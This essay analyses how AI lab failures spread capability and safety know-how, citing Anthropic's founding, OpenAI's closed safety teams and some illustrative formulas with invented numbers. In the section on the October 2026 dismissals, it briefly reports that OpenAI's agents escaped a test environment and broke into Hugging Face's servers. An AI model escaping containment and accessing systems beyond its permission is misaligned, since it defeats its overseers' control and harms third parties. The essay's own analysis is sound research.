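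If AI founders behave the same way, senior researchers who leave because their lab is careless will tighten safety practices at their new company, and those who leave because safety reviews slowed them down will loosen them. More junior founders will tend to repeat what they know. A failed lab with good safety routines could then have careful spinouts, provided its staff start companies instead of joining employers that have their own routines. Routines transfer more easily between law firms, though, because law firms consist of little besides people. Testing a frontier model also takes computing power and specialist staff, which a young company may not want to pay for.

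### The founding of Anthropic

In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei started Anthropic with nine other former OpenAI staff because of differences over safety, according to Gizmodo. Their departure is the strongest example of people taking safety know-how out of a lab, and they took capability know-how too. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Chris Olah had led work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had helped show how predictably models improve with more computing power.

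Published methods and individual skills transferred well. Within about a year of its founding, Anthropic was publishing interpretability research that continued Olah's earlier work, and in 2022 it described how it had trained an assistant with human feedback.

Anthropic's best-known safety routine took longer to develop and did not come from OpenAI. OpenAI had published nothing comparable when Anthropic's founders left, so they had to build it themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of risk. The first version committed the company to hold back training or release if it lacked the safeguards required for a model's level. Rivals could then study the policy as a working example. OpenAI released its own Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. If Anthropic had failed in 2022,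 its former staff would have had no such policy to take with them.

The same departure also created a new frontier competitor, Anthropic, which added to the pressure on OpenAI to release models quickly. If Anthropic had not been founded, OpenAI might have kept some of its best safety researchers, though managers who disagreed with them might have ignored them. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on how one weighs these effects, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

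Anthropic's founders took a lot of safety know-how with them, but they left a healthy company together, with safety as a shared purpose and investors willing to fund it. Staff leaving a failing lab might not take as much.

### Three safety teams at OpenAI

OpenAI has closed three teams that worked on long-term AI safety. These closures can show what happens to safety staff when a routine ends but the company survives.

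OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of future, human-level AI remained in August 2024. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Some of those who stayed moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

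Goldman names ten of the people who left, including Sutskever and Leike. At least four went to Anthropic: Leike, John Schulman, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. At least two of the ten helped found new AI labs. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, and Schulman left Anthropic within a year and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a team member whom OpenAI had dismissed a month before the team closed, started an investment fund.

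OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its chief economist and divided the others among existing teams. Brundage later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies.

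OpenAI had created the Mission Alignment team that September to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. In early 2026 the company disbanded the team and moved its seven employees to others, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

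All seven members of Mission Alignment still worked at OpenAI just after the company closed the team, so a count of departures would have shown no loss. But *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026) reports that Achiam lost his authority to review new products before launch, and that safety staff moved from an independent team into the business units. OpenAI says they still do similar work. If both accounts are right, the company kept the people and their skills but gave up part of its safety routine. A buyer that absorbs a failed lab could do the same and still truthfully announce that it has kept every safety researcher.

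Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving, and said people could now pursue OpenAI's mission outside the frontier labs too. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left that summer, as did the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). These departures may not all reflect disputes over safety, since OpenAI was replacing many senior managers at the time. One person told Axios that the wider changes were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

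Most of the former OpenAI safety staff whose moves are public have gone to Anthropic or to non-profits. In January 2026, *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) described Anthropic as continuing to draw alignment researchers away from OpenAI, whose safety research lead Andrea Vallone had just left. Anthropic already had more safety know-how than most of its competitors, so these hires strengthened it without doing much for companies that have little. Xiaomi or a new image-generation company might gain far more from one experienced safety tester, but safety researchers have less reason to join them. Capability researchers, by contrast, have founded or joined a wide range of companies.

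The non-profits may spread safety know-how more widely than another lab would. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR, which has assessed models and risks at several frontier developers. An evaluator can bring the same skill to many labs without building a frontier model. But it depends on those labs for access, and on their employees being free to talk to it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

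That dependence became a matter of public dispute on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

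OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not say what the information was.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the dismissed researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the dismissals could discourage other employees from disagreeing openly. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reported this concern.

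Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. On either account, sharing safety know-how between companies can conflict with keeping secrets. To explain how to monitor a model, a researcher may have to reveal something about how the company trained it. Confidentiality duties also restrict the sharing of capability know-how, but an engineer can quietly use remembered skills at a new employer. Managers can see work with an outside evaluator or a group of competitors, so they can stop it more easily.

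The three researchers can use their skills elsewhere, but they leave behind OpenAI's arrangement with METR and their access to the models involved in the incident. Their former colleagues still have both, though they may now be more cautious about using them.

### Safety frameworks at new labs

If founders reliably carried safety routines with them, companies founded by former frontier-lab staff should have published safety frameworks early. These documents describe which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Whether a company has published one is weak evidence of whether it has a working routine, because it can publish a framework and ignore it, or have good internal procedures and publish nothing.

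At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Five companies founded by former staff of leading labs had either signed the pledge or already published their own framework. The table also includes three more recent spinouts that did not sign.

| Company | Where founders had worked | Public safety framework |
|---|---|---|
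| Anthropic | OpenAI | September 2023, before the pledge |
| Cohere | Google | February 2025 |
| xAI | Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and others | Draft in February 2025, full version in August 2025 |
| Mistral | DeepMind and Meta | None by the February 2025 deadline |
| Inflection | DeepMind and others | None by the February 2025 deadline |
| Safe Superintelligence | Mainly OpenAI | None publicly known |
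| Thinking Machines Lab | Mainly OpenAI | None publicly known |
| Black Forest Labs | Stability AI | None publicly known, but it describes safety tests in documents released with some models |

Only Anthropic published a safety framework before it had promised to. Cohere and xAI released theirs in the month of the deadline, so the pledge explains the timing better than their founders' experience in earlier jobs. xAI's founders came from labs with considerable safety expertise, and within two years they had built models close to the frontier. Yet the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one only the following month, after researchers at rival labs criticised the omission. In this case capability know-how travelled faster than safety routines, though the reason may have been the owner's priorities rather than a gap in the staff's knowledge.

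Inflection is the closest example of what happens to a failed lab's commitments. It signed the pledge two months after most of its staff had gone to Microsoft. By then, the people best placed to write its framework worked under Microsoft's procedures, and Microsoft published its own framework by the deadline. The staff therefore did not necessarily move to a company with weaker routines, but whatever routines Inflection had developed did not survive as a separate example for others.

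A missing framework matters less at some of these companies. Black Forest Labs makes image models, which raise different risks from frontier language models, and Safe Superintelligence has not sold a product. California law requires a published framework only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which few spinouts will have in their early years.

A young lab may also lose the people who would run its safety reviews. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that three members of Thinking Machines' founding team left for OpenAI in a single week of January 2026, when Thinking Machines was valued at $12 billion. If a small company depends on one or two people to decide whether a model is safe to release, their departure can end its safety reviews even if the company is otherwise doing well.

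### Safety methods that customers want

Safety know-how might travel better than all this implies, because much of it makes products better. Goldman points out that researchers concerned with future AI developed some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest example. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Every company that sells a chatbot has a commercial reason to hire people who know the technique, so they would have no trouble finding work after their lab failed.

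A safety method that makes a model much more useful also makes it more capable. If a failed lab's expert on human feedback joins a new company, the new company's model may become both better behaved and easier to sell, and the company can use the extra revenue to train a larger one. So the move can't simply count as a safety gain that offsets the spread of capability.

Commercial demand also covers only the safety problems that customers notice. They will complain about an assistant that ignores instructions or insults them, but they won't notice if nobody tested whether it could help make a biological weapon, or if no one at the company had the authority to stop its training. Such testing and oversight cost money and delay releases, and a company that drops them may see no difference in its sales until something goes wrong.

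A failed lab's safety staff are likely to find work mainly on methods that improve their new employer's products, unless large customers or governments ask for evidence of testing before they buy or approve a model. A company that must supply this evidence has a reason to hire people who have run release reviews and to give them enough authority to run them again. The Seoul pledge had some of this effect on Cohere and xAI, although it carried no legal penalty.

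## Does failure spread more capability than success would have?

People who know how to build advanced AI also leave labs that are doing well, and in 2026 some of them raised more than a billion dollars within months of leaving. So a lab's failure adds to the spread of capability only if more know-how gets out than if the lab had survived.

### Spinouts from healthy labs

Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026, after 27 years, to start Discovery Loop. His co-founders, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, also came from Google, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026). They want to build AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that by 2 December the company had raised $1.2 billion and had a team of 43. Its agents had run more than 5,000 automated loops to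 improve its models, infrastructure and other parts of its work.

Discovery Loop fits the definition of a spinout only loosely, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, is one of its investors. It is still closer to a spinout than to a spin-off, because its founders, not Google's managers, set it up. Google had no money troubles, but it was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). That struggle may have encouraged people to leave.

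Other staff left Google DeepMind to found companies that year. On 30 January Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, broke the news that Silver was leaving to start Ineffable Intelligence. Silver thinks large language models can't reach superintelligence because they only recombine what people have written, so Ineffable is building agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds. It raised $1.1 billion in April. In September it gave six new people the title of co-founder, four of them from DeepMind. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, points out that three of those four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that reached the top level of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Much of the team's shared experience therefore predates DeepMind's reorganisation around Gemini, and may help little with training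 language models.

Jack Parker-Holder, Matthew McGill and Philip Ball left DeepMind's world-model team and founded Emulate in August. World models simulate how the physical world behaves, which makes them useful for training robots. Emulate was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million, though the terms could still change, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026).

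Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025, after about a year there, and founded Mirendil. In June 2026 they announced that they had raised $200 million. They plan to sell AI that does an AI researcher's work, such as designing experiments and running the next round of training. Their customers may have no machine-learning team. According to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026), the largest labs use such tools internally but forbid outsiders to use their models for this purpose. If Mirendil's product works, it could help far more organisations than its two founders could have joined.

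People have left OpenAI to found companies with very different aims. Miles Wang, who worked on reinforcement learning there, was leaving in July 2026 to start a drug-discovery company, and several colleagues planned to follow him. The company may look for new uses for approved drugs. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) relays a report that Wang was in talks to raise about $200 million, but he disputed the figures.

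Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple. Its only stated goal is to build a safe superintelligence. The company had raised about $7 billion before the chipmaker Nvidia invested in July 2026, and press reports put Nvidia's investment at another $5 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Only 33 people listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn. It expects Nvidia's investment to increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

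Babina's work on distress and her work with Howell on research spending suggested that healthy companies mostly lose people with marginal ideas, while troubled ones lose people with central ideas. These six companies only partly fit that pattern. Wang's fits, and Emulate may, but Mirendil, Discovery Loop and Safe Superintelligence all work on problems central to their founders' old employers. The spinouts from xAI and Stability AI mostly chose narrower work. But the six are not a fair sample of what healthy labs produce, because journalists write most about the companies that raise the most money, and investors may prefer ambitious plans.

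### How many founders does a lab produce?

The most useful count comes from Evertrace, a company that tracks founders. It identified 112 former DeepMind employees who had launched or planned a startup in about a year (Chandler, 2026, *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni*). Seventy were in the United States and 28 in Britain. Evertrace also classed 70 of the 112 as working mainly on AI itself, with smaller groups in areas such as health, biotechnology and robotics. But its co-founder Jacob Houlberg said this was "not a wave of generic foundation-model startups" (companies that train large general-purpose models). Most were applying AI to particular industries.

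Evertrace gives no headcount for DeepMind, so a rate needs an assumption. If DeepMind had 6,000 employees:

112 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 1.9 founders per 100 employees a year.

Some of the 112 probably left DeepMind years before they founded anything, so this rate overstates yearly departures. But Evertrace misses founders who keep their plans quiet, which may make the rate too low.

Other counts are even harder to turn into rates. TechCrunch's *The OpenAI mafia* lists 18 startups by former OpenAI employees, including Anthropic. Keenable's *51 startups by frontier-lab alumni have raised $10M+* (2026) lists 51 companies whose founders came from six groups of labs. That list, which software compiled from public web pages, leaves out smaller companies and any that are still secret.

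A healthy lab also supplies its rivals with staff. In *Google Is the Training Ground for Other AI Companies*, Pasricha examined the work histories of people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, and repeatedly found Google among their previous employers. All three companies learned from Google's former researchers while Google stayed in business.

Spinouts from healthy labs usually take a small group at a time. Mira Murati took about 20 people from OpenAI to Thinking Machines Lab, according to Verdict. When a 300-person lab closes, everyone leaves within months. Failure may therefore affect how many people leave together more than it affects who leaves.

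### A formula for the added spread

The comparison becomes clearer as a sum:

added spread = N × Σ (f − b) × v − K

N is the number of staff whose capability know-how is current. For each kind of destination, f is the share of them who go there within two years if the lab fails, b is the share who go there within two years if it survives, and v is how much one arrival there advances other developers. Σ adds the results for all destinations. K is what outsiders would have learned from the surviving lab's papers, new discoveries and products they could copy.

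One unit of v or K is the help one new researcher gives a developer that has plenty of computing power but has not yet trained a frontier model. If K is 30, the surviving lab's papers, products and discoveries would have helped other developers as much as 30 such hires.

K includes only what is lost when the lab fails. The lab's published papers and open models remain available, so they count only to the extent that they become less useful without a working example, as patents did in the disk-drive industry. K is smaller if a buyer keeps publishing the lab's research.

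The formula also leaves out the lab's own progress, which stops when the lab fails. A positive result therefore means that other developers gain know-how, but not necessarily that AI as a whole advances faster or that more companies end up at the frontier, since one company has left it.

### Three ways for a 300-person lab to fail

Suppose a lab has 300 employees, of whom 200 have current capability know-how. It could be absorbed by a leading lab, it could become insolvent and scatter its staff mostly into startups, or it could decline slowly and still be in business after two years. All the numbers in this table are invented:

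| Where people are after two years | Value of one arrival (v) | Lab survives (b) | Absorbed (f) | Scattered (f) | Slow decline (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading labs | 0.2 | 15% | 75% | 30% | 25% |
| Companies with plenty of compute but no frontier model | 1 | 5% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Startups with little compute | 0.3 | 5% | 10% | 45% | 15% |
| Outside AI development | 0 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
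| Still at the lab | 0 | 70% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The earlier evidence supports only the order of the values, not their sizes. A leading lab already knows most of what a newcomer could tell it, and a startup with little compute can't use much of what its founders know about large training runs. A spinout that has raised a billion dollars belongs with the companies that have plenty of compute. The figure of 5 per cent for staff who leave a surviving lab for startups is roughly in line with the DeepMind estimate, which would give 3.7 per cent over two years for founders alone.

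K is set at 30, of which 20 stands for new papers and discoveries and 10 for products that others could copy. If a leading lab absorbs the staff:

200 × [(0.75 − 0.15) × 0.2 + (0.05 − 0.05) × 1 + (0.10 − 0.05) × 0.3] − 30 = 27 − 30 = −3

Failure spreads slightly less capability than survival would have. Many more people move than if the lab had survived, but most of them go where their knowledge is least new. If the staff scatter instead:

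200 × [(0.30 − 0.15) × 0.2 + (0.15 − 0.05) × 1 + (0.45 − 0.05) × 0.3] − 30 = 50 − 30 = +20

Failure spreads more capability here. Almost half of the 50 comes from people joining startups. Another 20 comes from just 20 extra people who join companies with the computing power to catch up.

Slow decline needs two changes. Know-how goes out of date quickly, so people who leave a lab that is falling behind have less to offer than people who leave a healthy one. Assume that each is worth a third less. The lab also goes on selling products that others can copy, so K falls to 20:

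200 × [⅔ × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3) − (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.3)] − 20 = 26 − 19 − 20 = −13

A one-third discount may be too large, because the most able people tend to leave first, while their knowledge is still current. With no discount, the result would be zero.

### Which inputs change the answer?

The table below changes one input at a time and rounds the results to whole units.

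| Change | Absorbed | Scattered | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | +20 | −13 |
| The lab would have taught outsiders nothing (K = 0) | +27 | +50 | +7 |
| It would have taught them three times as much | −63 | −40 | −53 |
| Arrivals at leading labs are worth nothing | −27 | +14 | −14 |
| Arrivals at leading labs are worth 0.5 | +33 | +29 | −12 |
| Arrivals at startups with little compute are worth nothing | −6 | −4 | −16 |
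| Half as many people leave the surviving lab | +7 | +30 | −4 |

K is the only input in the table that can reverse all three results, and it varies widely between labs. For Safe Superintelligence it would be close to zero at present. The company has no product to copy and no revenue (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*), and it keeps its research secret. Outsiders learn almost nothing from it while it survives, so nearly any departures caused by its failure would add to the spread. That would change if it released a model, which Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) described in August as a possibility. A lab that regularly publishes open weights and detailed papers might have a K of 90 or more. If such a lab closed, other developers could lose more from the end of its publications than they gained by hiring its staff.

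The result for absorption is too close to zero to mean much. It turns positive if v, the value of one arrival at a leading lab, is 0.23 instead of 0.2, and nobody can measure v that precisely. The right value depends partly on what counts as spread. If the concern is how many companies can build frontier models, v should be zero, because the buyer could already build them. It should be much higher if the concern is how fast the leading company moves, particularly if the failed lab had methods the buyer lacked.

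The choice of buyer makes a bigger difference. Suppose the same 75 per cent of staff go to a large company that has plenty of compute but no frontier model of its own, roughly Microsoft's position when it hired Inflection's team. People who arrive together know many of the same things, so assume that each is worth only 0.4 and not 1:

200 × [(0.05 − 0.15) × 0.2 + (0.75 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 1) + (0.10 − 0.05) × 0.3] − 30 = 49 − 30 = +19

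This result is almost the same as for a lab whose staff scatter, even though most of the team stays together. Discounting for overlapping knowledge may also be wrong. If a team's shared habits are worth more than its members' separate skills, each person could be worth more in a group than alone, and the result would be even higher.

The result for scattering turns negative if an arrival at a startup with little compute is worth less than 0.05. That could happen if nearly all the founders went into drug discovery or customer service and never trained large models again. It is less likely if many of them start companies like Mirendil, which aims to enable other organisations to do AI research.

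The formula may overstate the effect of hiring in all three cases. A rival that fills 50 vacancies with people from a failed lab doesn't hire the 50 it would otherwise have found elsewhere, some of whom might have come from other leading labs. The rival gains only the difference between the two groups, which could be small. This substitution matters less when companies create jobs for a team that has become available, as Microsoft did.

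Two years is also an arbitrary period, and a longer one favours the conclusion that survival spreads more. In the example, the surviving lab loses 30 per cent of its 200 technical staff in two years, or about 30 people a year. If it replaces them and trains the replacements:

200 ÷ 30 ≈ 6.7 years

After about seven years, more people will have left the surviving lab than would have left if it had failed today, and the later ones will have learned newer methods. But some of the people hired to replace them would have learned similar skills at another lab if this one had closed, so the true figure is probably longer than seven years. Speed can also matter more than the total. If AI changes greatly in the next two or three years, know-how that spreads in the seventh year may make little difference to anything people worry about now.

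### The same calculation for safety know-how

Safety know-how needs its own inputs because employers treat it differently. Suppose 40 of the lab's 300 employees work on safety. One unit now equals the help several developers get when an experienced tester joins an independent evaluator. The other inputs are again invented. An arrival at a leading lab is worth 0.2 units, one at a small startup 0.1, and one at a company with compute but no frontier model 0.5, since its managers might not let the person delay anything.

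If the lab survives, 5 per cent of these staff go to evaluators within two years, 15 per cent to leading labs, 5 per cent to companies with compute and 5 per cent to startups. If it fails and its staff scatter, the shares are 20, 40, 10 and 20 per cent. Set K at 15, for the safety research that the lab would have published and the policies that rivals might have copied:

40 × [(0.20 − 0.05) × 1 + (0.40 − 0.15) × 0.2 + (0.10 − 0.05) × 0.5 + (0.20 − 0.05) × 0.1] − 15 = 9.6 − 15 ≈ −5

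With these inputs, failure spreads more capability know-how and less safety know-how than survival would have. The two results are in different units, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

The safety result turns positive if K is below 9.6, as it might be for a lab that published little safety research. The result also depends heavily on the evaluators, which account for 6 of the 9.6 units. If nobody joined them after the failure and the other shares stayed the same, the 9.6 would fall to 1.6.

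K for safety could be high even at a secretive lab. A company that fears helping its rivals build stronger models may still want them to copy its safety methods. If it publishes its safety research but keeps its training methods secret, its K is near zero for capability and large for safety. When its staff scatter, the example gives +50 for capability and −5 for safety, the worst combination in these calculations for a founder who wanted to make AI safer. This assumes that outsiders would have used the lab's safety research. If rivals would have ignored it, they lose little when the lab fails.

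### Why Babina's 21 per cent does not fit the formula

Babina's finding that financial distress increased departures to startups by 21 per cent looks like a ready-made value for f − b. It is a percentage of a small number, however, and amounts to only about 0.32 percentage points. For the 200 people in the example:

Using 21 per cent as a share of staff gives 42 extra founders (200 × 0.21). Using it correctly gives 0.6 (200 × 0.0032).

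The mistake would make the number about 65 times too large. But 0.6 is the effect of one standard deviation more debt during an industry slump, so it isn't the right number for a failed lab either. Babina deliberately did not use bankruptcies to measure distress, because she wanted to separate the effect of a lack of money from that of a lack of good ideas. To find out how much capability a lab's failure spreads, however, researchers need to count everyone who leaves, whatever the reason.

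The size of the effect also depends on whom the study counts. When Babina counted only the top earner at each new firm, who is more likely to be the main founder than the next four earners, the same amount of extra debt predicted a 34 per cent increase.

The new firms in her data also have little in common with AI spinouts. About a third were in retail, restaurants and other trade, and a typical one had about five employees in its first year. Of the studies she cites, Puri and Zarutskie (2012) found that only 0.11 per cent of new American firms ever receive venture capital, and Gompers and colleagues (2005) found that about ten in every million public-company employees joined the executive team of a new venture-backed startup. Companies like Discovery Loop or Mirendil are so rare in such data that they hardly affect the average.

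Finally, the 21 per cent covers only moves to new companies. The formula also requires the extra moves to established companies, which Babina could not estimate precisely, and v and K, which she had no reason to measure.

### Data that could replace the guesses

Employment records could replace f and b. The records Babina used cover more than 96 per cent of private-sector jobs in the participating states. A similar study with California records could follow everyone who worked at an AI lab, including the engineers whom journalists never mention. It should begin about three years before a lab fails and compare the lab with similar ones that survived. The Census Bureau limits what researchers may publish about small groups, so they would probably have to combine several labs rather than report on one by name. Records also take years to become available, and by then the know-how will be old.

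Job titles and contributor lists on technical papers would give a rough estimate of N, but they can't show whether someone's knowledge is still current.

Researchers could estimate v using Mertens and colleagues' company effects, which measure how much better a company's models score than their compute predicts. If the effect rises at companies after they hire a failed lab's staff, but not at similar companies that didn't hire them, the staff probably contributed. The comparison would need several models from each company before and after the hiring, and reliable figures for training compute, which many leading developers keep secret.

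K is harder to estimate because it concerns papers and products that a failed lab never released. Researchers could count how many new models use designs or methods from labs that are still operating, and measure how quickly rivals match those labs' products. Hoetker and Agarwal similarly used surviving disk-drive firms to estimate what a failed firm's patents would have contributed if the firm had survived. For AI, researchers would also need to count copying that leaves no citation, such as distillation.

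Only a few ambitious labs have failed so far, so even complete records would leave f uncertain. The baseline share b would be much easier to estimate, because many labs are still in business and people leave them every month. Halving b changed the result for absorption from negative to positive, so better figures for healthy labs alone would help show what failure adds.

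## What should a lab that may fail do about it?

A lab's founders, managers and funders can do the most to limit the capabilities its failure would spread if they act while it still has money and most of its staff. Once it is insolvent, creditors come first, and some of the best people have probably left. The first choice is therefore whether to found the lab.

### The case for a safety-motivated lab

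Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest public argument for such a lab. It mainly argues that useful safety research needs frontier models, for four reasons. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having models debate a question, work only if the models are capable enough. Researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from experiments on large models.

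An outside evaluator could in principle study frontier models without building any, so these reasons don't by themselves justify a new developer. Anthropic adds that safety research needs an organisation practised in applying the results to real systems, and that powerful AI may be coming regardless of what Anthropic does. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet" that it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that the company wanted to show that a careful lab can succeed commercially, so that companies would compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI.

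Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety-motivated research could speed up dangerous technology. To limit this risk, it generally did not publish its capability research. It also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. By September 2026, Amodei thought that developers also had to slow down. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic will not slow down much unless the whole industry does.

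### The case against

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the leading labs, argues against taking safety jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. Most of his reasons also apply to founding a lab. He thinks safety researchers cannot keep up with the engineers who make models larger and connect them to more of the world. He also argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies sell them, and that research on dangerous abilities can inspire others to build those abilities. In his view, competition changes what a lab works on, and a lab's reputation for safety helps it recruit idealistic people and influence politicians.

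A writer at 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, replied that working at such a lab can be the best step for some people. Another commenter argued that if safety-minded people turn down these jobs, less careful people will take them. This argument is weaker for founding a lab than for joining one. An existing lab will probably fill a vacancy anyway, but a new lab creates jobs and trains people who might otherwise never have learned to build frontier models. Its founders therefore need the stronger claim that other developers would have made the same progress at about the same time.

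On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". They also accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, despite having weakened its safety pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

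Some of the signatories had worked at other AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs River AI; Ed Newton-Rex, formerly of Stability AI; and Connor Leahy, who used to run the AI safety start-up Conjecture and now works for the campaign group ControlAI. But the signatories want very different things. They include Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to advance faster, and the founder of PauseAI, which wants to stop frontier training. Their signatures are evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they don't show that the signatories agree nobody should found a safety-motivated lab.

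### What the risk of failure adds

Neither side says much about what happens if the lab fails. The software designer Andy Matuschak comes closest in his notes on *Core views*, where he objects that Anthropic does not discuss the incentives of its founders, funders, employees or ex-employees. He expects all of them to have strong reasons to speed AI up. He also asks whether other labs would take any notice of the safety work Anthropic publishes.

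A simple formula shows where failure enters the decision:

value of founding = (1 − p) × benefit if the lab lasts − harm from running it − p × extra harm if it fails

Here p is the chance of failure. Suppose the benefit is 10 units, the harm from running the lab is 3 and the extra harm from failure is 2. All three numbers are invented:

With a 50 per cent chance of failure, the value is 0.5 × 10 − 3 − 0.5 × 2 = +1. It reaches zero when the chance of failure is about 58 per cent (7 ÷ 12). If failure caused no extra harm, the value would reach zero at 70 per cent.

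In this example, a 50 per cent chance of failure removes 5 units of expected benefit and adds only 1 unit of expected harm, so the lost benefit matters more. The 3 units of harm from running the lab, which include training people and adding to competition, remain even if it fails. A founder who believes in the calculated bet therefore has to believe that the lab will be careful and will probably last. The formula is too harsh on labs that publish useful safety work before they fail, since part of their benefit survives.

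A collapse that scatters a lab's staff could spread more capability than the lab's survival would, as in the earlier numerical scenarios. Critics who think a lab should never have existed, and who persuade investors to abandon it, should therefore care how it closes.

People who want to improve AI safety can also join an independent evaluator or start a smaller research group. Such a group teaches its staff less about training frontier models, so it would spread fewer capabilities if it failed. But it depends on developers for access to their best models.

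### How many people should know the full recipe?

A lab can limit what departing staff take with them by letting fewer people know the full training recipe, meaning the data mix, the settings and the order of the steps. Britain's atomic bomb project shows why this could work. Its scientists had worked on only some parts of the American bomb, and they needed five years to copy it.

Suppose a rival hires 10 of a lab's 200 technical staff at random:

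If 40 of the 200 know the full recipe, the rival has about a 90 per cent chance of hiring at least one of them. If only 5 know it, the chance is about 23 per cent.

However, rivals don't hire at random, and they will try hardest to hire those five. The main advantage may be that a lab can afford to make generous offers to five people to stay until the end, but not to forty.

Secrecy inside a lab has several drawbacks. Engineers find faults more slowly when they cannot see the whole training run. Hugging Face's team fixed its noisy loss curve quickly because someone recognised the problem from earlier work, which will happen less often in a lab that splits up its knowledge. If two of the five people who know the full recipe leave, a healthy lab could be in serious trouble. Safety staff also need to know how the lab trained a model to judge what might be wrong with it, so at least one of them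 should know the full recipe.

### What to publish while the lab is healthy

Anthropic's policy of publishing safety research and withholding most capability research has a second advantage if the lab fails. Outsiders already have the safety work, while much of the capability work stays with people who can be asked to keep it confidential. Publishing early also gives outsiders time to ask the team questions. A safety method that a lab publishes in its last week would lack a working example from the start, much like a defunct disk-drive firm's patents.

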